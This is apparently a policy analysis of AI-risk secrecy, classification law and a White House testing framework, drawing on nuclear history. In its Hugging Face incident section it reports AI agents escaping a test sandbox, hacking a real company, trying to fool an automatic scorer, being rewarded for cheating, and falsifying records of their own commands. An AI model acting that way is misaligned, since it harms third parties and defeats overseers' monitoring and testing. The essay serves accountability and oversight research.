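No US law makes the dangers of AI secret the way the Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapon designs secret. But by late 2026 the government was classifying some of what it learned from testing the strongest models, and the White House had declined to publish its terms for testing them. AI companies have most of the other information about these dangers. They publish much of it but mostly decide for themselves what to leave out.

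### Nuclear information from a chatbot

Restricted Data is secret whoever produces it, and its definition doesn't require the producer to be a person. Language models routinely combine public material, and Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model that tells a user how to build a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the instructions from public sources. Their main precedent is the 1979 case against *The Progressive*. The magazine's writer, Howard Morland, had used interviews and public material, but the government argued that the danger lay in setting out certain concepts together for the first time.

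The law might apply differently depending on whether a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. If the company keeps the weights on its own computers, it can filter the answers, and perhaps only an answer that gets past the filter would be Restricted Data. If it publishes the weights and anyone can extract nuclear secrets from them, Zhang and Henderson think the weights themselves may be "born secret" from the moment training put the information there. A company could then have a secret without knowing it, and could not take it back after publication.

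Communicating Restricted Data is a crime only if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe the data will be used to injure it. In the *Progressive* case, the judge seemed to infer that the defendants had reason to believe this from how harmful the information was. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a court could reason the same way about an AI developer, especially one that had already warned publicly that its models might help people build nuclear weapons. If they are right, the law discourages companies from publishing frank warnings, because a warning could be used as evidence against them.

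The argument is plausible but untested. It rests on a preliminary injunction that binds no other court, and Zhang and Henderson cite no case in which a court has applied the doctrine to a model. The doctrine covers only nuclear information, so a finding that a model can break into computer networks, help someone make a virus or deceive its operators is not Restricted Data.

Even testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons would produce some results that don't fit the definition. Reporting that a model answered 40 of 50 questions correctly reveals nothing about how to build a bomb, though publishing the questions and answers might.

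### What a president can classify

Ordinary classification rests on Barack Obama's 2009 order. Officials can classify information under it only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had someone else produce it. The information must also fall into a listed category, and its disclosure must be reasonably likely to damage national security. The categories include the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure that matter to national security, so the results of a government test of a model's hacking ability would easily qualify.

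The ownership condition prevents officials from classifying a private company's own research. If OpenAI's staff discover on their own computers that a new model can attack power grids, no official can classify their report. Lending the model to the government does not change this, because Obama's order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and the borrowing agency did not originate the model. Officials can classify the results if the company does the work under a government contract or uses classified material in it.

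The boundary is less clear in practice. An engineer with a clearance who has read the government's assessment of a model may later independently find a weakness that the assessment describes. She would be free to discuss her own finding, but she might have to prove it was hers, and a cautious company lawyer would probably tell her to say nothing.

A 1951 law lets officials order applicants to keep patent applications secret, even for private inventions. A company can avoid such an order by not applying for a patent.

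### What a new secrecy law could add

Congress could extend secrecy to private research by copying the Atomic Energy Act and defining a category of AI information that is secret from the moment anyone creates it, but it has not done so. When Congress passed that act in 1946, most Americans who understood the bomb worked or had worked for the government. Private companies now do most of the frontier AI research in the United States. An American law also could not stop a Chinese laboratory from making and publishing a discovery that the law made secret.

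The definition would be hard to write because dangerous AI capabilities, unlike nuclear weapons and materials, have no clear boundary. A definition broad enough to cover them might also cover what a paying customer learns by asking a chatbot questions.

It is also unclear what the courts would allow. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the "born secret" rule is compatible with freedom of speech. In 1999 a panel of a federal appeals court held that the government could not require a licence before a mathematician published his encryption software. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

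| Legal route | What it could reach | What it could not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Nuclear weapons information in a model's answers, and perhaps in published weights | Risks from hacking, biology or loss of control |
| Presidential classification | Government tests, and company work done for the government | A company's own research |
| A new statute | Private research, if Congress defined it that way and the courts agreed | Discoveries made abroad or already public |

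### Nuclear tests behind closed doors

A company cannot easily judge on its own whether a model's nuclear answers are dangerous, because it would have to compare them with real weapon designs. Since February 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has partnered with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons. In the report that accompanied Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic said that the agency's experts, rather than the company, tested the model for nuclear risk. They gave Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, so the company did not see everything the government knew about the model. Anthropic did not publish the results.

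The two also built a classifier, a program that sorts nuclear questions into harmless and worrying ones. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests. Outsiders can learn roughly which questions the classifier flags by testing them on Claude, but they cannot see the evidence the agency used to decide what it should flag.

Keeping the questions and answers secret is easy to defend, since a good answer to a hard question about bomb design would be Restricted Data. It is harder to see why the government could not publish a general verdict, such as whether a model gave government experts any help beyond what a good textbook offers.

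### The White House framework

The government began to formalise its testing of AI models' hacking ability on 2 June 2026, when President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

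Trump also told officials to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can ask whether a model qualifies, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", some of whom they choose together with the government. Nondisclosure terms apply, and officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A clause in the order bars using this part to create a compulsory licence.

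The framework built on existing arrangements. Google, Microsoft and others had agreed in May to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

Trump administration officials finished the AI framework on time, but an official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details on 4 August, the day of the White House briefing, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The next day, Semafor reported that the White House did not plan to release the details.

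CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and that participating companies did not have to release their results or even reveal that they had taken part. OpenAI submitted its GPT-6 Astra model. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests American models before release and publishes some of its findings.

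The order uses the word "classified" to describe the measuring process, not the framework, but WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, treats the whole framework as classified. If the framework is not classified, the White House is withholding it, as the AEC withheld the update of its reactor-accident study.

### The complaint and the defence

Critics compare the framework with safety testing for medicines and cars, where, as Semafor's columnist puts it, regulators do not use secret methods. The critics argue that a secret process gives the public little reason to believe that officials can judge a model properly.

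A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups has asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, also objects on competition grounds, because the large companies have read the rules and most open-source developers have not. A company that missed the August briefing has to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. WSGR Data Advisor warns that even participants may learn little about how officials judged their models, that the order sets no deadlines for a response, and that participants have few ways to challenge the NSA's decision.

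Semafor's columnist reports the critics' complaint but also offers a defence: "there isn't a ball to hide yet". The columnist argues that nobody can certify a language model as safe, and that private companies know more about AI safety than the government does. On this view, early access mainly gives the government a head start in understanding what new models can do in attack and defence, knowledge it would want to keep private anyway.

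This is a good defence of secret test questions and scores. Developers could train their models to pass a published test, and an attacker might learn from detailed results which model to use and for what. But the defence does not explain why the public cannot know which models the framework covers, how long a review takes, or who sees the results, since none of these details would help an attacker. If the framework contains very little, publishing it would do little harm.

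The critics' comparison with medicines has a weakness, though. A regulator that approves a drug tells patients they can take it, but the White House has given no such assurance about AI models, and a company can lawfully release a model without submitting it. The comparison is stronger if companies do not feel free to refuse, which is presumably why Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

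### Who holds the results

Trump gave the decisions about covered models to the National Security Agency (NSA), a military intelligence agency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian body that publishes technical standards, has only a consulting role in that part of the order. A threat to sue like Myron Cherry's would be weaker against the NSA, because a 1959 law lets it refuse to release even unclassified information about its activities. Officials could also refuse to release material that companies had given them in confidence, because the Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets.

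The order does not mention Congress. A separate law requires the president to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, the same wording once used for the AEC's duty to the Joint Committee. It is uncertain whether testing an American company's model counts as an intelligence activity.

On 4 October Trump gave the intelligence agencies a larger part in AI policy. He named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" that will coordinate federal AI policy. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the government's personnel chief. The group reports to Trump and his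 chief of staff.

Clayton said the group would have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report would be due in early February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement. The group will also review how the government receives reports of breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the group's charter.

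The appointment does not by itself make anything secret. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose main job is making companies disclose information, from 2017 to 2020, and Trump said the group would consult consumers and public interest groups. But an intelligence chief has a legal duty to protect intelligence sources and methods, and Clayton will advise on where reports of AI incidents should go.

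Some of those reports already go to the government. In October, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break their operators' rules during training or testing. One recommended step is to notify the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

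### What companies publish and what they keep

Companies usually publish a system card with a new model, which reports what the model can do, how it behaved in safety tests, and what safeguards the company added. *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, mentions one for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models in November 2026. Companies sometimes publish reports on their own failures too, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July. These documents tell the public far more than the AEC did about reactor accidents in 1965.

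The company still chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes the report. It also leaves out much of what an outside scientist would need to check the results. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it declined to disclose the model's size, training data, computing power or training method, citing competition and safety. Leading American companies have mostly done the same. A reader can compare the scores in two system cards but often cannot repeat the tests, because the company does not release the questions or the version of the model without safeguards.

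Employees know more, but contracts limit what they can reveal. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that AI companies had substantial non-public information about the risks of their systems, and had only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society.

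A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, and the largest must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must say what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Under such a rule, the AEC could still have left the damage estimate out of its 1965 letter to Congress, but it would have had to disclose the omission.

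The largest developers must also send California regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which are exempt from the state's public records law. Zhang and Henderson point out that federal authority over nuclear information may override some state laws on nuclear risk.

Companies have also agreed to let more people inspect their work. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to aim to have a committee of each board review compliance by 31 January 2027. The milestones listed in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* do not include publishing the auditors' findings. An auditor hired by a company also answers at least partly to that company.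 OpenAI has separately brought in outside evaluators, whom Zvi calls "somewhat embedded".

### Weaknesses in encryption

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some encryption in use. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies added that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA also urged the owners of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

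The agencies did not identify the affected systems. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, posted a statement the next day that named no algorithms and gave no technical details. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, understands that the people who know more are "sworn to secrecy". He thinks that by speaking publicly they would risk losing access to information about the most significant event in their field during their careers. He does not claim first-hand knowledge, and it is not clear whether the secrecy rests on classification, contracts or informal promises.

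The companies were free to publish their own research and sometimes did. Two days before the announcement, Anthropic published work on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind most of the new post-quantum algorithms. Soghoian warns that people were confusing this work with the undisclosed discoveries.

The NSA's guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. This did not show that anyone had broken those methods, because the government had not approved them for its own networks in the first place. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

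A strong reason to keep the details secret, at least for a time, is that an exact description of a weakness can show attackers how to exploit it. A skilled attacker would know where to look from the algorithm's name alone. But without the details, a hospital or bank that relies on the algorithm cannot tell whether to replace it this month or over several years. At the meeting on 3 December, officials and the accord's signatories repeated that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but cryptographers without access to the discoveries could not check this.

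## Whether classification would weaken outside scrutiny of AI safety

In December 2026 the US government told cryptographers that newly discovered weaknesses in encryption posed no immediate threat, and they had to take its word. David Pesonen was in much the same position in 1965, when he asked the AEC for its study of reactor accidents and got a two-page letter. The nuclear cases suggest an argument against classifying what officials and companies learn about the dangers of frontier AI:

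1. A body with a stake in a technology tends to hold back bad findings about it.
2. Outsiders catch dangers that insiders miss, or force into the open dangers that insiders know about but cannot get anyone to act on.
3. Classification shuts those outsiders out.

If all of this is true, classification would leave more of AI's dangers uncorrected. The nuclear record supports a weaker version of the argument.

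### The premises and the nuclear record

The commissioners withheld the update of WASH-740 mainly because they feared that publishing it would slow the growth of nuclear power. But the same agency had published the original study in 1957 and a report on fallout in 1955. Its stake in the technology made it slow and selective in publishing bad news, especially when a finding threatened something it wanted soon, such as the insurance law.

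AI companies have a stake in selling their models, and the government has interests of its own. The White House wants American companies to lead the world. The NSA, which decides which models the testing framework covers, also exploits software weaknesses to break into foreign computers, so it has a reason to keep quiet about a model that finds them.

On emergency cooling, outsiders mostly made the AEC act on what its own engineers already knew. The evidence is therefore much stronger that outsiders force action than that they catch what insiders miss.

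The AEC never classified the update, but kept it from the public for eight years by calling it unfinished. A ban on classifying AI hazards would therefore not guarantee openness. But outsiders gained access to the AEC's reactor research through scientists who were free to talk and through Myron Cherry's threat of a lawsuit. Classification would have closed both routes, making the concealment much harder to undo.

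Cherry's method already works less well for AI. A coalition of advocates asked for the testing framework by letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026), and a nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. The nonprofit soon received 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to the AI critic Gary Marcus (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The government later declined to hand over key documents despite its September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

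The AEC's advisory committee also complicates the argument, because it won better cooling systems in private, though it made no progress on research funding. Classification would leave such reviewers in place but shut out the people who can complain publicly when officials ignore the reviewers, and those people mattered most on emergency cooling.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best recent test of the argument is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. While the company was measuring how well several of its models could hack, some of the AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped their closed test environment, exchanged messages on an improvised board and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

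Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so the next day, according to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The first announcement therefore came from the victim, which, like the *Lucky Dragon*, was outside the control of those who held the rest of the facts. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who want independent bodies to check AI companies, argue that the public knows of that summer's hacking failures only because the companies chose to tell. This is too simple for the break-in itself, but it is right about who was responsible, because Hugging Face could not have told the public whose agents they were.

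On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. On the same day two nonprofits that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, published a joint 91-page report.

OpenAI's main contribution was an account of its own failures, summarised in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents had begun leaving messages for each other during training in May. One internal team saw some of this activity late that month, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand its significance, and the company resumed testing. OpenAI also traced the behaviour to training. In a run that contributed to the main model, agents tried increasingly often to cheat by probing the systems around them, and were rewarded for it. No outsider could have found this without the company's training records.

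Another of its findings concerned the test itself, a published set of 898 hacking tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, some of which may be impossible, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up than a solved one:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times

Any company that gives agents hard tasks, a lot of time and no acceptable way to give up can learn from this. But OpenAI left the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents out of its report, which Forlini found notably less technical than the one Hugging Face had published in July.

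The outside investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that some 700 agents joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also found from the agents' written reasoning that most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This corrected news reports that the agents wanted to steal the answers, which they could already produce.

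The agents had also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command, though only in small trials. This matters to every company that monitors its agents by reading such records.

OpenAI, by contrast, described the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, though it too found that many agents continued because of the scorer. Readers can see this difference in emphasis because both accounts are public.

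The investigators also improved the evidence. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. It shared a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI deserves credit for sharing that set, but it might not have assembled it if outsiders had not complained about the first one.

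OpenAI set narrow limits on the review. Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood researcher who took part, writes in a summary under the same title that the agreement did not cover whether the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, or whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were any good. Those are the questions most like the ones Kendall and Ford asked about emergency cooling.

OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public, and it allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced its choices in drafting the report. METR deserves credit for disclosing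 this, but that influence is a good reason not to treat the report as a full substitute for an investigation the company cannot limit.

### What classification would have closed

Under the present rules no official could have classified either report, because OpenAI did the research itself on its own computers. Officials could have kept the reports secret if the test had been classified government work, or if Congress had made AI research secret from its creation, as it did with nuclear data. The entries below are judgments about how officials would probably have applied such rules.

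| Finding | Who published it | Classified government test | AI research secret from creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Open | Open, perhaps without technical detail |
| The attackers were OpenAI's agents | OpenAI | Closed until officials released it | Probably closed |
| OpenAI's monitoring missed the attack | OpenAI | Probably closed | Uncertain |
| Training had rewarded similar behaviour | OpenAI | Closed if the contract covered training | Closed |
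| The agents' numbers, motives and false records | METR and Redwood | Closed | Closed |

The rule against classifying information to conceal an error would not have helped much. Explaining how the monitoring failed requires describing what the agents could do, and an official could in good faith call that a national security matter. Investigators with clearances could still have written their report, but only for readers who also had clearances.

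OpenAI would also have lost the right to publish. A company that withholds a finding can still decide to publish it when its staff object, a victim speaks up or a journalist calls, but once officials have classified the finding, the company needs their permission to do so.

If the reports had been classified, the people who missed them would have included state legislators, who do not normally see classified federal reports. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), issued on 3 September by the sponsors of three state laws, cited recent reports of agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies as a "warning shot". Officials might still have briefed other AI companies in confidence, which would have preserved some of the technical lessons, but nobody outside that circle could have pressed OpenAI about the changes it promised.

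### Five kinds of information

The harm done by secrecy depends on what is kept secret. Some kinds of information are far more useful to outside reviewers than to attackers, while others are far more useful to attackers.

| Information | What outside reviewers do with it | What publication could cost | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Look for causes, check the fixes, compare companies | Weaknesses that others have not repaired; trade secrets | The minor reactor accidents in Clifford Beck's 1965 draft |
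| Evaluation scores | Repeat the tests, compare models, follow trends | An attacker learns which model to use | Brookhaven's damage estimates |
| Test methods | Judge whether a test measures the danger | Developers, or the models, learn to pass the test | Computer programs for emergency cooling |
| Exploitable detail | Confirm that a weakness is real and that a repair works | Direct misuse | The composition of the Bravo ash |
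| Signs of fast progress in automated AI research | Check companies' claims and warn of a sudden acceleration | Rivals learn what is possible and may hurry | Yields of hydrogen bombs, loosely |

The case for publication is strongest for incident reports. In May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents had knowingly acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A reader of one company's report might blame an incident on that company's carelessness, but not after reading about all 44. To find the root cause of a serious incident, METR wants investigators to have the full transcripts, run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. The most thorough investigations would also retrain a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour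 disappeared. This work takes weeks or months. An incident report can reveal a flaw that others have yet to repair, which is a reason to delay publication until they have repaired it, but seldom a reason to withhold the report for years.

Canada's industry department, ISED, takes a similar view of evaluation scores. According to its *What information should AI evaluators share?*, evaluators should share as much as they can, so that others can judge the quality of a test and repeat it where feasible. In the United States, by contrast, the Commerce Department's small AI testing centre has stopped publishing its reports, and Congress began asking why in August, according to an Associated Press story in El Comercio, *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*.

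The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has shown that an agency can publish a test's result while keeping its methods secret. In the spring of 2026 it covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, and in under 12 hours got information from each that could help someone carry out an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) explains that the GAO's report gives the overall result but leaves out the prompts and the methods used to get around the safeguards. The detailed findings also do not identify which model did what. Anthropic objected that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the models, and the GAO agreed. A classified report would probably have reached the companies too, but the public would not have seen Anthropic's objection or the GAO's agreement.

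Test methods are a harder case, because a developer that has seen the questions can train a model to answer them, and an evaluator who has close access to a model can learn trade secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need privacy and that current arrangements protect evaluators poorly. Publishing everything also has risks. Some of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet, read the paper and code for the ExploitGym test, and worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks.

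A method that outsiders cannot examine can stay in use after insiders have found it faulty, as happened with the Atomic Energy Commission's computer programs for emergency reactor cooling. AI evaluators could publish how a test works and how they score it while keeping the questions secret, as examiners do. Outsiders could then debate whether the test measures the right thing without being able to cheat on it.

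Officials have the best reason to keep details secret when attackers could exploit them. Very few outsiders need working instructions for an attack, and those who do can usually get them privately. Security researchers normally tell the software's maker first and publish after the repair. OpenAI notified the company whose software its agents had exploited. The ash from the Bravo test revealed a weapon design that its owners could not simply repair. A software weakness, by contrast, loses most of its value to an attacker once everyone has installed the fix, though hospitals and small firms can take a long time to do so.

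Automated AI research means AI systems writing the code and running the experiments that produce better AI systems. If it sped up progress a great deal, governments would have less time to respond to new dangers, so early signs of it are valuable. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares evidence from Anthropic and Epoch AI, an independent research group. Anthropic's measurements suggest that its Mythos models began a steeper trend in capability, while Epoch's showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Neither result settles the question, but if officials had classified Anthropic's figures, or Epoch had been unable to test the models, outsiders could not have noticed the disagreement.

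A rival who learns that automated research works may try harder to copy it, even without learning how it works. President Eisenhower had a similar worry in 1955 about publishing the sizes of hydrogen bombs. The Institute for Progress still wants companies to share information on these trends publicly, along with much tighter security for model weights. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a less open approach, in which developers would give their measurements to a government centre that would inform policymakers. But it also warns that a lack of shared measurements could make companies and countries race harder.

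### The case for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for treating AI as a national security secret in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in 2024. He wants to protect model weights and the "algorithmic secrets" that companies use to train models. The weights are stored in a large file, so a spy who copies it gets the result of years of work. He estimates that better algorithms alone make training roughly three times as efficient every year, or about ten times as efficient over two years. Stealing the algorithmic secrets could therefore help China more than a computing cluster ten times as large.

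He also argues that if the United States leads by a year or two, it can slow down at the most dangerous stage, but with a lead of a month or two it would have to race. On this view, leaks make AI more dangerous even if the thieves never attack anyone. He argues that companies alone cannot stop a determined state, because only a government can vet employees thoroughly and threaten leakers with prison.

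Advocates of secrecy can point to a success in nuclear history. In 1940 physicists who feared a German bomb held back a paper showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, quote this account from Arvin Quist's history of classification. They treat the Atomic Energy Act as a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research that could help hostile groups, though they do not specifically recommend such classification. They warn that courts would probably demand proof of a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety before letting officials stop a scientist from publishing.

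The advocates are largely right about weights. Anyone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and the owner cannot get the weights back. But weights and training methods are different from findings about danger, so someone could accept everything Aschenbrenner says and still want companies to publish incidents, test results and the reasons their safeguards failed. Sella Nevo, the lead author of a RAND report on securing weights, says that even the strictest security would apply only to the small groups who work directly with the weights, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Most laboratory staff and outside reviewers would not need to work under it.

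The two kinds of information overlap. An agent's written reasoning can reveal how a company trained it, which is presumably why OpenAI limited the number of excerpts. METR paraphrased many of the passages it did not quote, so readers saw less of the evidence but still learned the finding. The AEC could similarly have given a rounded figure for the area that Bravo contaminated.

The graphite story also supports the advocates less than it seems to. The German error lasted because nobody who knew better could correct it, and an error in a secret American test of an AI model could last for the same reason. Nuclear weapons are also hard to make even for someone who knows the physics, because enriched uranium and plutonium are scarce. Mark and Scher themselves say that secrecy's effect on the spread of the bomb may have been indirect.

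Rivalry with China can even be a reason to publish. A Chinese laboratory that reads how OpenAI's agents escaped may contain its own agents better, which would make Americans safer too. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to use its talks with China to agree on guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. That would be difficult if American officials could not discuss the evidence.

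The Semafor columnist who defended the secrecy of the White House framework compared AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and science to become safe. The comparison supports publishing incidents, because aviation investigators publish what they learn from crashes for every airline to use. The columnist added that the comparison has a limit, since society cannot rely on learning from its mistake afterwards if AI escapes human control, as it one day could. This makes smaller incidents more valuable, because they may be the only warnings.

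### Reviewers with clearances

One compromise would be to keep the information secret but let some outsiders see it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the secret standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch its errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and experience with the agencies involved, and they take no money from the AI companies.

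This would be a clear improvement and would probably catch mistakes in the tests. But the centres depend on the Pentagon for money, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The AEC's laboratories were in a similar position, and the AEC cut its contractor's comments on what the failed cooling tests meant. The centres' staff could tell the NSA it was wrong, but if the NSA disagreed, they could not tell anyone else.

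Clearances would also exclude many experts. AI Frontiers reports that, by some measures, nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, and many of them might never pass the background checks.

OpenAI's plan includes publication, which the AEC's advisory committee gave up in 1966. The government centre would test the most capable models on classified computers before release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and the company would have to publish the findings and say what it did about them. Readers could then see when the company had refused a recommendation. However, the centre has stopped publishing. It has no permanent director, and its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Officials recently asked it to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted by the Associated Press. Critics fear that the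 White House could change or suppress its findings, though others think the closer connection might bring it more money and influence.

The European Union also examines models closely without publishing everything it sees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a London defence institute, points out that European officials can demand documents, evaluate models and bring in independent experts, under powers set out in public law. Because the American threshold is secret, companies and critics cannot tell whether officials have applied it consistently. An agency can keep its evidence confidential while making its powers and standards public.

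### When the alternative is company secrecy

Even if officials did not classify information on AI risk, much of it would stay secret because companies hold it. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies and report independently. Reuters then reported, in a story carried by The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that both had sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October the companies wanted strict editorial control, according to two people familiar with the talks.

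Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information and did not seek to approve whole reports. Reuters also saw a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A contractor who needs a company's permission to publish is in much the same position as a cleared reviewer who needs an official's.

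Company secrecy is still easier to break than classification. An employee who leaks a company's secrets may be fired or sued but usually does not face prison. Even so, six of the 13 people who signed the 2024 open letter from AI company staff stayed anonymous, and the signatories complained that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing their concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", as The Hill reported. A legislature can override such agreements, and California already requires some disclosure, but a state cannot override federal classification.

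Classification could improve scrutiny in one way. A company might show a cleared government inspector things that it would never show METR, because the inspector cannot publish them or take them to a competitor. If the law gave inspectors the power to demand whatever they needed, more people outside the company might understand its dangers than do now, even though the public would know less. The AEC's regulators saw a good deal of reactor makers' proprietary work in this way. But the White House framework is voluntary and includes no such power, so at present it adds government secrecy without guaranteeing officials access to what companies would rather hide.

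### Where the analogy fails

The AEC owned the laboratories, so one agency could keep the whole subject quiet to protect its interests. AI companies compete, and one may be glad to reveal a rival's failure. The government may also want to know about a danger that a company would prefer to hide. Concealment should therefore be less complete than it was in 1965. But the companies share an interest in avoiding strict regulation, and in 1965 two competing industries, coal and nuclear, agreed to stop attacking each other over safety.

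Software is easier to copy than a reactor, which strengthens the case for guarding model weights. But easy copying also makes the dangers of a released model hard to hide, as the ash on the *Lucky Dragon* was. Millions of people use the model, and any of them can test it, as the GAO did with four ordinary chatbots. An unreleased model is easier to keep from outsiders, like the AEC's study of accidents that had not happened. An internal model that customers could not use drove most of the Hugging Face attack. The nuclear cases are therefore most relevant to the models that companies have not released, which are also the ones governments want to see first.

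AI also has far more independent experts than reactor safety had in Kendall's time. Kendall and a few colleagues had to learn reactor engineering as they went along, while today's outside researchers include people who have trained large models themselves. But having more experts does not help if they lose access to the models, and officials can restrict access without classifying anything. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two newest models. The company cut off every customer to avoid breaking the order, according to RUSI.

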